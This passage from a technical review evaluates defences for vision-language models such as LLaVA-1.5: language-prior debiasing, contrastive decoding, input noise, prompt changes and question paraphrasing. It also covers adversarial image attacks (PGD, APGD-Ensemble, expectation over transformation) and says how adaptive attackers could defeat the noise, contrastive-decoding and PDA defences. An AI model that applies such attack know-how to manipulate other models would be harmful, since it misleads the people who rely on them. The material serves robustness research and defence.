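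LLaVA-1.5 doesn't reason step by step by default, so an experiment on this would have to start by fine-tuning it, as Wang, Han and colleagues did. Using the same fine-tuning with each encoder would keep the comparison fair. The evaluator could then run all three of Wang, Han and colleagues' attacks and count a question as survived only if the model's own newly generated output is still correct after every attempt.

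The robust model will keep more correct answers under attack, including some on harder questions where its reasoning may be worse. The fairest comparison of consistency therefore uses only questions that both models still answer correctly, and is reported with the number of answers that stay correct. A strong attack on standard CLIP may leave very few such questions, so the experiment should include perturbation budgets well below 4/255.

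## Reducing prior reliance and sensitivity to perturbation

A developer can also try several remedies that leave the vision encoder unchanged. Some make the model rely less on its language prior, and others make attacks less effective.

The developer needs to know which failure has occurred. If LLaVA answers "yellow" for a clean photograph of a green banana, the visual tokens may well encode the green peel, but the model gives them too little weight. If it answers "yellow" only after an attacker has perturbed the photograph, the visual tokens probably lack the peel's color or encode the wrong one, and giving them more weight could make things worse.

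### Training a model to rely less on the prior

The question-only adversary, from Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee's 2018 paper, makes it harder to guess the answer from the model's own representation of the question. The VQA model turns the question into a vector. A second network, the adversary, receives only that vector and tries to predict the answer. Training then has two opposed aims:

$$\min_{f,\,h}\;\max_{g}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQA}}(f, h) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Q}}(g, h)$$

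Here h is the question encoder, f is the rest of the VQA model, g is the adversary and λ sets the adversary's influence. Training adjusts the adversary to lower its loss, 𝓛_Q, and the question encoder to raise that loss while still helping the full model to answer. A further term rewards the full model when its predictions are more certain with the image than the adversary's are without it.

On VQA-CP, the dataset whose common answers change between training and testing, this raised the Stacked Attention Network's accuracy from about 25% to 33%, with almost no loss on VQA v2. A stronger model of the time gained less than two points.

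Adversarial training can't remove all the information that lets a model guess the answer from the question without also damaging the encoding of the question. The vector for "What color is the banana?" has to encode that the question is about a banana and its colour, which is enough to guess "yellow". If training removed that information, the model could not identify what to look for in the image.

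Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, keep the prior during training and subtract it at the end. They train a question-only branch along with the full model. For each answer a, they then take the score with both inputs and subtract the score the answer would get from the question alone:

$$\text{score}(a) = Z_a(q, v) - Z_a(q, \varnothing)$$

"Counterfactual VQA: A Cause-Effect Look at Language Bias" (Niu et al., 2021) reduces reliance on language priors at test time. It takes the model's output for the question and image, and subtracts the output for the same question with a constant in place of the image. This raised a baseline model's accuracy on VQA-CP from about 40% to 54% and left its accuracy on VQA v2 at about 63%. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, so it may not reflect better answers to questions about colours or objects.

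VQA-CP can also reward a model for over-correcting, because the answers that were common in training are less common in the test set. A model trained mostly on exceptions can learn to avoid "yellow" even when the banana is yellow. Learned-Mixin+H, a 2019 method by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, gives less weight in training to questions that a question-only model already answers correctly. It did well on VQA-CP, but its score on VQA v2 fell from about 63% to 56%. Debiasing results should therefore be reported on both VQA-CP and VQA v2.

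These methods suit models that pick from a fixed list of answers and learn their priors from one dataset. LLaVA's language model also has priors learned from ordinary text, and training on a VQA dataset can't easily remove those.

Singla and colleagues trained a current model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. They rewarded correct answers in the right format and kept the vision encoder frozen. They trained a separate set of added weights for each of their four kinds of rewritten question. Accuracy on 100 held-out questions rose by 17.1 to 26.7 points, depending on the kind. On questions from sources outside the training data, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%.

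With 100 questions, a gain of 17.1 points has a 95% margin of error of about ±13 points, so the improvement is probably real. It is less clear that the model learned to use the image more, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful observation. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect better formatting, but they treat the results on unfamiliar questions as unaffected. However, a model that learned to end with a clearly marked answer would do better on any question set. Running the trained model without the image would show whether its prior had also grown stronger.

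### How visual contrastive decoding works

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) needs no training. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model twice for each token, once with the original image v and once with a heavily noised copy v′. They then combine the two sets of logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

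$$\ell_{\text{VCD}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid v', x)$$

Here x is the question, y is a candidate token and α sets the strength of the contrast. The model's predictions from the noised copy should mostly reflect the prior, so a token that is equally likely with and without the noise gets no boost.

The additive account of evidence from Barua and colleagues helps to show what this does. For two competing answers, let the log-odds with the original image be π₀ + e, where π₀ is the prior and e is the visual evidence. With the noised image they are π₀ + e′. Then VCD gives

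$$(1+\alpha)(\pi_0 + e) - \alpha(\pi_0 + e') = \pi_0 + e + \alpha(e - e')$$

If the noise removes all the evidence, e′ is zero and the result is π₀ + (1 + α)e. On this account, VCD leaves the prior unchanged and amplifies the visual evidence. With α = 1, the setting Leng and colleagues use, the visual evidence gets twice the weight of the prior.

In probabilities, each answer's new weight is its original probability times the ratio of its original probability to its noised one, with that ratio raised to the power α. Suppose "green" and "yellow" are the only candidates for the green banana:

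| Input | P("green") | P("yellow") |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Noised image | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| After VCD with α = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The weight of "green" is 0.40²/0.10 = 1.6, and the weight of "yellow" is 0.60²/0.90 = 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.80 and 0.20, so the answer changes from "yellow" to "green".

The subtraction can also promote nonsense, because a token with a tiny probability on both images may still have a large ratio between the two. Leng and colleagues therefore discard every token whose probability on the original image is less than a tenth of the top token's, but this also limits which errors VCD can correct. If the model gives "yellow" 0.95 and "green" 0.05 on the original image, the filter discards "green" and the model answers "yellow" regardless of its probabilities on the noised copy.

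### Does noise bring out the prior?

Leng and colleagues illustrate their assumption with a picture of a black banana among colourful fruit. As they add noise, the probability of "black" falls below that of "yellow" and "green". They also found that when images are distorted, models more often mention absent objects that are common in the COCO photographs or, if the picture contains a dining table, that often appear with one.

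They describe this as noise amplifying the prior. The banana example fits a simpler explanation just as well, in which the prior stays the same and the evidence against it weakens. Either explanation would justify the subtraction, provided that the noised copy contains little other information.

That condition often fails. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding*, compared what models write about original and noised images and found that over 30% of the image-related words were the same. VCD therefore subtracts some of the evidence it is meant to strengthen. They instead use a different photograph for the second run, which cut the overlap to about 0.11%. They choose the photograph that CLIP rates as least similar to the original, though they suggest a random one would do.

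They also try to preserve the part of the language prior that keeps sentences fluent. If the model's next-token distributions for the two images are almost the same, it decodes as usual. Otherwise it applies the contrast, with α between 1 and 3.

The results on POPE look good at first. The table covers LLaVA-1.5 on the hardest version of the test, where the questions about absent objects name things that often occur with the objects in the picture. Half the questions concern objects that are present, so we can use accuracy and F1 to estimate how often the model answered "yes" for present objects and for absent ones.

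| Decoding | Accuracy | F1 | "Yes" when present (derived) | "Yes" when absent (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.95% | 77.13 | 78% | 24% |
| VCD | 77.27% | 78.19 | 81% | 27% |
| Different image | 78.60% | 80.30 | 87% | 30% |

Both methods helped the model find more of the objects in the image, but also made it report more objects that were absent. If the methods mainly suppressed misleading priors, these false reports should have become less frequent.

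The form of the question may explain the increase. When the second image is an unrelated photograph, the object being asked about is usually missing from it, so the model leans towards "no". Subtracting that response pushes the final answer towards "yes". A badly degraded copy could have the same effect, since in one of Lan and colleagues' tests LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" to every question about a black image.

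### What the CONCOR benchmark finds

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, saw the same shift in their yes/no tests. With VCD, LLaVA's "yes" answers rose from 74.36% to 76.64% for present objects and from 8.11% to 10.36% for absent ones, while overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. They also found that the filter reduced hallucinations in descriptions for all four methods they tried, although it doesn't change the subtraction. Some of VCD's published gains, which reach 7.4 points of F1 on POPE, may come from the filter, because Leng and colleagues compared VCD with plain random sampling, which sometimes picks unlikely tokens that the filter would have removed.

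CONCOR tests the subtraction alone. It has 2,000 COCO photographs, each with a question that offers five objects. In the main version only one of the five is in the picture, and some of the others are objects that often accompany what is there. The benchmark reads both sets of logits at the point where the model is about to answer, before any filtering. For a true option g and a false one h, it computes

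$$\text{CGM}(g, h) = \big[\ell_o(g) - \ell_d(g)\big] - \big[\ell_o(h) - \ell_d(h)\big]$$

where ℓ_o is the logit from the original input and ℓ_d the logit from the contrasting one. A positive value means that the subtraction helps the true option against the false one. In the banana example, this value for "green" against "yellow" is about 1.8. If the noised copy had given "green" 0.60 instead of 0.10, the value would be negative, and VCD would lower the probability of "green" from 0.40 to 0.23.

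The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over the false options, show large differences between methods:

| Method | What changes in the second run | Share of questions where it favours the true object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | No second run | None | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | Noise on the image | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | A disruptive instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
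| SID | Visual tokens, selected by relevance | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | Visual tokens, selected by attention | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD corrected 62 answers but changed 100 from right to wrong, which lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, with a 95% margin of about ±1.2. AvisC corrected 255 and changed 15 from right to wrong. Raising α amplifies the subtraction's existing effect, so it helped AvisC and ICD and made VCD worse. SID also lost accuracy, because its adjustments were often large but sometimes moved the model toward the wrong answer.

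Chen and colleagues repeated the main test on three other models. VCD lowered accuracy on all three, and AvisC raised it. ICD was less consistent, and it lowered InstructBLIP-13B's accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. That model was already close to the 20% expected from guessing, so it may have had trouble with the format.

This is good evidence against choosing VCD by default, at least for questions about objects. It doesn't cover colours, counts or printed words. The filter was also left out on purpose, so a complete VCD system might do somewhat better than it does in the table.

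### Subtracting from an attacked image

None of these contrastive decoding results involves an attacked image. What follows is an inference from the formula, not a measured result.

This example reuses the invented log-odds for the green banana from the discussion of fallback, where positive values favour "green". It assumes that noise removes all the visual evidence, so the noised copy always gives the blind value of −2.08.

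| Original input | Log-odds before VCD | After VCD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 2.89 | 7.86 |
| Attack that erases the evidence | −1.95 | −1.82 |
| Attack that creates false evidence | −4.55 | −7.02 |

If the attack has erased the evidence for "green", VCD has almost nothing to amplify, and the model still answers "yellow" from its prior. If the attack has created false evidence for a yellow banana, VCD amplifies that instead and makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. VCD also can't recover the correct answer once the probability of "green" has dropped below a tenth of that of "yellow", because the filter then excludes "green".

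VCD could do even more harm if noise disrupts the attack, and there is some reason to expect that it does. Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.10 and "yellow" 0.90 on the attacked image, but 0.40 and 0.60 on the noised copy. The noised copy is the better guide, but VCD subtracts it, and the probability of "green" falls from 0.10 to about 0.02. VCD usually adds enough noise to hide most of the picture, so this may happen less often than it would with light noise. A developer worried about attacks should run the attack with VCD switched on and let the attacker compute gradients through both runs of the model.

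### Adding random noise to the input

A noise defence answers from the noised image, the opposite of what VCD does. Malik and colleagues tested this defence on LLaVA with standard CLIP, adding uniform or Gaussian noise to every image before encoding.

For the attacker who expects the noise, they ran APGD-Ensemble on the average loss over several draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

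$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\mathcal{L}(x + \delta + \eta,\, p,\, y)\big]$$

The random noise η raised accuracy from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and had little effect on clean images.

The visual features suggest that noise disturbs the attack's coordinated pixel changes more than it disturbs the picture. Adding noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of clean and attacked images from 0.53 to 0.71. In the model with a robust encoder and adversarial tuning, the features already matched closely, and noise hardly changed the similarity.

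Some of the increase to 0.71 might come from noise making the features of different images more alike, rather than from recovered information. Comparing each attacked image with clean photographs of other scenes would check this. The evaluator should also measure the fallback rate with the noise on, because if noise changes the answer about a ripe banana from "purple" to "yellow", accuracy rises whether the model has recovered the colour or returned to its prior.

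Fully adaptive attackers, which Malik and colleagues warn about, seriously limit this defence. An attacker who averages over the noise gets only a rough estimate of the gradient, and each extra draw takes another pass through the model. More draws, more steps or a search designed around the defence could make the attack stronger. The noise is therefore worth adding when the attacker probably hasn't prepared for it, such as when someone reuses an image made against a public model, but it doesn't support a claim about worst-case accuracy.

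### Changing the prompt

Prompt changes are even easier to apply, but the evidence for them is much weaker. Malik and colleagues tried telling the model that the image might contain an adversarial perturbation, telling it that the image certainly did, and adding a random string or sentence at the start of the prompt. The captioning scores given earlier show that none of these changes helped the standard model much under APGD-Ensemble.

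The same changes gave some further benefit to models with robust encoders. That seems reasonable, because a warning can only help a model that still has usable visual tokens. These tests used captions, so they don't show whether a warning would improve VQA answers. It might even make them worse, if it led the model to rely on the wording of the question instead of the image.

### Asking the question in several ways

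Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, also change the text, but they ask many questions instead of one. PDA stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation:

1. A text-only language model rewrites the question in five ways.
2. It splits each version into three simpler questions, each about one visible fact.
3. The vision-language model answers all 15 simpler questions about the image.
4. The text model combines each set of three into one answer, and the majority of the five answers wins.

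For the banana, the simpler questions might be whether there is a fruit in the bowl, whether the fruit is a banana and what colour its peel is. An attack that makes a model answer "What color is the banana?" incorrectly may leave some of these answers unchanged, as Zhang and colleagues' tests with many questions suggest.

Under a PGD attack at 2/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 44.5% on VQA v2 without a defence, 70.3% with FARE and 75.4% with PDA. Its accuracy on clean images was 86.2% without PDA and 87.1% with it. The model with PDA still scored between 70% and 74% when attacks averaged the loss over PDA's paraphrases, simpler questions or both.

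Those attacks were probably too weak to settle the matter. Without a defence, LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 45% to 39% as the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255, and a similarly flat curve had shown that plain APGD was weak. In *Robust-LLaVA*, APGD-Ensemble had already brought a similar model down to 4.28% at 2/255. Averaging over both of PDA's steps also did less damage (74%) than averaging over the simpler questions alone (70%), even though it matches the real procedure more closely, so the search may not have come near the worst case.

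A feature attack might be more dangerous because it can make the answers to many questions wrong at once. If Zhang and colleagues' results for InstructBLIP carry over to LLaVA, asking 15 questions about the same corrupted features won't help much.

PDA may also recover some answers from the language prior. The text model never sees the image, but it writes the simpler questions and combines the replies. Xu and colleagues tested several text models in this role. With Llama-3.1-8B, four vision-language models scored 58.0%, 58.4%, 58.0% and 61.2% on attacked VQA v2 images. Without a defence, the same four had ranged from 47.2% to 88.0%, so PDA lowered the best model's score by nearly 27 points. The narrow range of scores with PDA suggests that the text model influenced the final answers more than the images did. GPT-4.1 mini did much better as the text model. Running PDA on black images would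 show how much of that accuracy depends on the image.

In one timing test, the full procedure increased the time per image from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. A lighter version, which skips the simpler questions and votes over five paraphrases, took 5.5 seconds and raised LLaVA's accuracy under attack from 47.2% to 58.4%.

Two much simpler defences did surprisingly well in the same PGD comparison. JPEG compression reached 68%, and random changes to the image reached 70%, or 80% when combined with PDA. An attacker could prepare for these defences too, so they need the same kind of adaptive test as added noise.

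### Supplying the intermediate answers

Singla and colleagues also gave models simpler questions, but supplied the correct answers with them. Each model received the image, a rewritten question and one of three kinds of example. The example was either the original question about the same image, a set of sub-questions written all at once, or a set written one after another in a chat. Accuracy rose most when the example matched the way in which Gemini had written the target question:

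| How Gemini wrote the target question | Best example to supply | Average gain over eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| By rewriting the original question | The original question and its answer | 8.0 points |
| From sub-questions written all at once | Those sub-questions and their answers | 18.0 points |
| From sub-questions written in a chat | Those sub-questions and their answers | 18.5 points |

Singla and colleagues conclude that the questions are answerable and that models fail because they don't gather the necessary visual evidence. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to judge because the examples contain facts about the same image the model is asked about. If the text already includes the fact that the peel is green, a model can answer "green" without using the image. Testing the models on the same examples without the image would show how much of the gain comes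 from reading the supplied answers.

For the same reason, most users couldn't use this as a remedy, since someone who knew the answers to the sub-questions would seldom need the model. It is more useful for diagnosis. If supplying the correct intermediate facts fixes the final answer, the model can combine facts but probably had trouble extracting them. If it doesn't, better vision alone is unlikely to help.

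### Choosing a remedy

The table matches each remedy to the result that would justify trying it. The last row is for comparison, since it changes the encoder.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Cost | Strongest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On clean images, the model repeats the common answers of its training set | Question-only adversary or counterfactual VQA | Retraining, and a risk of over-correction | VQA-CP, without an attack |
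| On clean images, the blind answer narrowly beats the correct one | Contrastive decoding, preferably AvisC | A second run for every token | CONCOR, without an attack |
| On clean images, the model fails questions that combine several visual facts | Reinforcement learning on such questions | Training data with reliable answers | Questions from unfamiliar sources, without an attack |
| The model answers correctly once it has the intermediate facts | Correct sub-questions and answers in the prompt | Someone must already know the facts | Rewritten questions about clean images |
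| An attack changes the answer, and random noise changes it back | Noise on every input image | Little clean accuracy | APGD-Ensemble averaged over the noise, but not a fully adaptive attack |
| An attack spoils one wording of a question but not others | PDA | About 3.4 times the running time | PGD averaged over PDA's own rewording, at 2/255 |
| A robust model still fails under attack | A warning or random text in the prompt | Almost nothing | Small gains on captions under APGD-Ensemble |
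| The model fails when the attacker knows the whole system | A robust encoder trained on web-scale data | Some clean accuracy, and retraining the language model | APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, with about half of clean accuracy left |
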